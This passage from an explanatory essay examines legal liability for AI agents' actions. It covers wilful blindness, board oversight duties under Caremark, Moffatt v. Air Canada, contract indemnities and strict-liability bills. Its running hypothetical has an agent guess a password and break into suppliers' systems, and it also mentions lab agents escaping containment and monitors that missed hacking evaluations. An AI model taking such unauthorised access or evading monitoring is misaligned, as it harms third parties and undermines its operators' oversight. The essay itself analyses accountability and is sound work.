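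The comparison also assumes that a company knows only what its people know. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes a white paper in which Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose letting courts treat an agent's conduct as intentional and attribute it to the companies or people behind it. Courts would weigh five factors, including how persistently the agent pursued its goal and whether anyone can reconstruct its behaviour. Under this approach, the agent's written decision to guess a password could count against the wholesaler even if no human had read it. The five factors are not yet a recognised legal test. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at an October panel also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent committed an unlawful act.

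### Wilful blindness

The law partly addresses people who avoid learning facts that could make them liable. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered a Hong Kong company, Pentalpha, that had bought one of SEB's deep fryers and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents that its fryer might infringe, but did not tell him about the copying. He found none, but SEB did have a patent, and it accused Pentalpha of inducing other companies to infringe it, a claim that requires proof of knowledge.

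The Court held that wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge if a defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Pentalpha did both. The standard requires more than recklessness or negligence. The Court borrowed the idea from criminal law and applied it in a civil case.

If the wholesaler's IT manager hears on Tuesday that the break-in came from the company's own network, suspects the agent, and tells staff not to look at its log, a court could well find him wilfully blind. XYC's network administrator received a similar order. If the wholesaler never thought about the log, it meets neither condition for wilful blindness.

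The first condition is harder to apply to a company with many agents. Suppose a company expects one run in 1,000 to involve unauthorised access, and its agents complete 10,000 runs a week. The chance of at least one break-in that week is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995%, but the chance that any particular log records one is 0.1%. The company was almost certain that its agents were breaking into other people's computers, but it did not believe that any particular break-in was probable, so whether it meets the condition depends on which of these is the fact in question.

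American trial courts have faced a similar question about patents. In 2019 a federal judge in Texas let a case proceed against the phone maker HTC over an alleged policy of telling employees not to read other companies' patents. Other judges have been less willing to let a case proceed on the basis of a general policy alone.

The second condition leaves a bigger gap, because most companies can avoid reading a log without taking deliberate steps, just by not hiring anyone to read it. Deleting logs after 24 hours might qualify as a deliberate step, but the company would say it did so to save on storage, and a prosecutor would need an email or a witness to prove otherwise. Wilful blindness therefore works well when a company orders its staff not to look, but it is poorly suited to ordinary neglect. The "reason to know" test that Hawley and Murphy propose for developers would cover more of that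 neglect, since it does not require deliberate avoidance.

### What has to reach the board

After an expensive incident, shareholders may want to hold the company's leaders personally responsible for failing to find out about the problem. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a duty of oversight since the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious legal risks to their attention, and must respond to the red flags it produces.

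Directors are liable for failing in oversight only if they acted in bad faith. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said that shareholders must show either that the directors completely failed to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million after its staff failed to file suspicious activity reports. Its directors won because they had set up a reasonable reporting system, even though it didn't prevent the problem.

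The *Caremark* judge called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Shareholders usually have to describe specific evidence of bad faith before they can force the company to hand over its internal records. They can ask to inspect some documents first, but a 2025 change in Delaware law mostly limits them to formal papers such as minutes and materials prepared for the board, so they would rarely see an agent's log at this stage.

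Two cases survived this early test because the board papers contained so little about safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sued after contaminated products killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety and no procedure for managers to report on it. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed, stressing that food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 a lower Delaware court let shareholders sue Boeing's directors on similar grounds after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

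The same court extended the duty to officers in 2023, in a case against David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources at McDonald's. Shareholders alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. The court ruled that officers must gather information about the areas they run and report red flags upwards. The case ended a few weeks later without a finding that he was liable.

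Keeping agents contained is arguably as important to an AI laboratory as food safety is to an ice cream maker. The laboratory's directors would need to know which agents could reach outside systems and which activity was unmonitored. They would also need prompt reports of serious breakouts, including who decided to restart the agents afterwards. No court would expect directors to read the agents' logs themselves, but a quarterly chart of alerts closed would not be enough. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's main blind spot was that its monitors did not cover its hacking evaluations, which a board paper could have reported in one line.

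Under the *McDonald's* decision, a research executive who learned of the May sighting and kept quiet might also be liable. Shareholders would still have to prove bad faith, which would be difficult if the executive had honestly mistaken the agents' message board for a curiosity. The board of an ordinary business like the wholesaler could reasonably leave oversight of one data-collecting agent to management.

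Delaware's rule encourages boards to have a reporting system, but it does less to ensure that the reports are good. Directors who receive a blunt warning and postpone discussing it are at greater risk of liability than those who receive vague, reassuring summaries, who are hard to accuse of consciously ignoring anything.

Public authorities can also sue executives on other grounds. Dickinson Wright reports that Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging unfair or deceptive business practices. Altman would have to defend himself in that case without the protection that *Caremark* gives directors against shareholders.

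### When a review comes too late to be a defence

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

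In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. Reading the chat log the next morning would have helped the airline only if it had also contacted him before he relied on the answer. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Because this was not strict liability, evidence of regular testing might have been relevant. The airline would still have had to explain why a customer should check one part of its website against another.

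Contract law can be stricter. Dickinson Wright notes that a law adopted by nearly every US state lets an electronic agent bind a company to a contract that no human has reviewed. If the wholesaler's agent orders 10,000 boxes instead of 1,000, the wholesaler may have to pay for all of them, and finding the mistake in the log afterwards does not cancel the order.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Stanciuc reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

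If either proposal became law in that form, the wholesaler's suppliers could sue the agent's developer without proving what anyone had known or read. They could sue even if the developer had never seen the log, which the wholesaler may keep on its own servers. Developers would then have a strong reason to demand access to customers' logs, or to build agents that refuse to guess passwords.

### "Solely responsible"

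Developers can also use contracts to pass the cost to their customers. Dickinson Wright quotes updated commercial terms from one of the biggest providers that make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If the wholesaler accepted such terms, it would struggle to recover its losses from the provider.

A contract does not bind people who never agreed to it, so the suppliers could still sue the provider if the law gave them a claim. But if the wholesaler had also promised to reimburse the provider for such claims, the provider could pay the suppliers $100,000 and then bill the wholesaler for it. A law that made developers strictly liable could therefore leave their customers paying unless it also restricted these promises.

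Hawley proposed such a restriction in September 2025 with the Democrat Dick Durbin. Their AI LEAD Act would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited liability for harm from an AI system, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The bill would treat a deployer as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

The customer should arguably bear some responsibility, because it chooses the agent's task and passwords and can usually open its log. The wholesaler could have prevented its agent from trying more than one password. But it could not retrain the model not to guess passwords, and the word "solely" leaves the provider with little financial reason to do so.

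### The case for and against strict liability

The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that the threat of lawsuits will do more than new rules to keep AI safe. Under existing law, plaintiffs often have to prove negligence, and the defendant usually holds the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, calls this an "impossible burden" when only a few laboratories have the details of design, training and safety decisions.

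The burden of proof also affects whether companies read their logs. The wholesaler's annual review costs $26,000 and prevents a loss of $60,000. If the second supplier had only a 40% chance of proving negligence, the wholesaler could expect to pay $24,000 for skipping the review, which is less than the review costs. Strict liability would restore the wholesaler's incentive to read the log, because the supplier would not have to prove negligence.

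Strict liability also makes a company pay for the first break-in, which no review could have prevented, so the company has a reason to restrict the agent beforehand or not use it for that task. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators at a September hearing to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also sees a role for criminal law but said the need to prove intent could limit it.

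Opponents worry about the cost to the industry. Several Republicans at the same hearing stressed the need to keep up with China, and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that Hawley's earlier proposals would set back American AI and the economy. A large laboratory could absorb the wholesaler's $100,000, but a three-person start-up might go bankrupt and leave the suppliers with nothing. Mandatory insurance could help, and Keith reports that the October panel discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs insurance for nuclear accidents. Insurers might then require log review as a condition of cover, though they have little claims history to price it with.

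The proposals also differ in strictness. The Future of Life Institute would apply strict liability only to the most powerful systems, and only when they cause catastrophic harm, so its proposal would not help the wholesaler's suppliers. The AI LEAD Act would require a claimant to show a defective condition that was unreasonably dangerous, as Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) explains. Proving that an agent is defective may be easier than proving that someone should have read its log, but it can still require expensive experts.

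Another difficulty is deciding who should be strictly liable. If only the developer pays, the wholesaler has less reason to open a log that only it can see. If only the wholesaler pays, the developer has less reason to fix a fault that may affect thousands of other customers. The law could make both liable to the victim and let them divide the cost according to what each could have prevented. This would preserve both incentives but produce more litigation.

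Strict liability gives companies a reason to find out what their agents have done, but also a reason not to disclose it. If the first supplier never discovers who deleted its orders, the wholesaler saves $40,000 by saying nothing. Strict liability would therefore have to be combined with a duty to report incidents. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". It has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. An auditor with access to the logs would make it much harder for a developer to hide an incident or claim not to have known about it.
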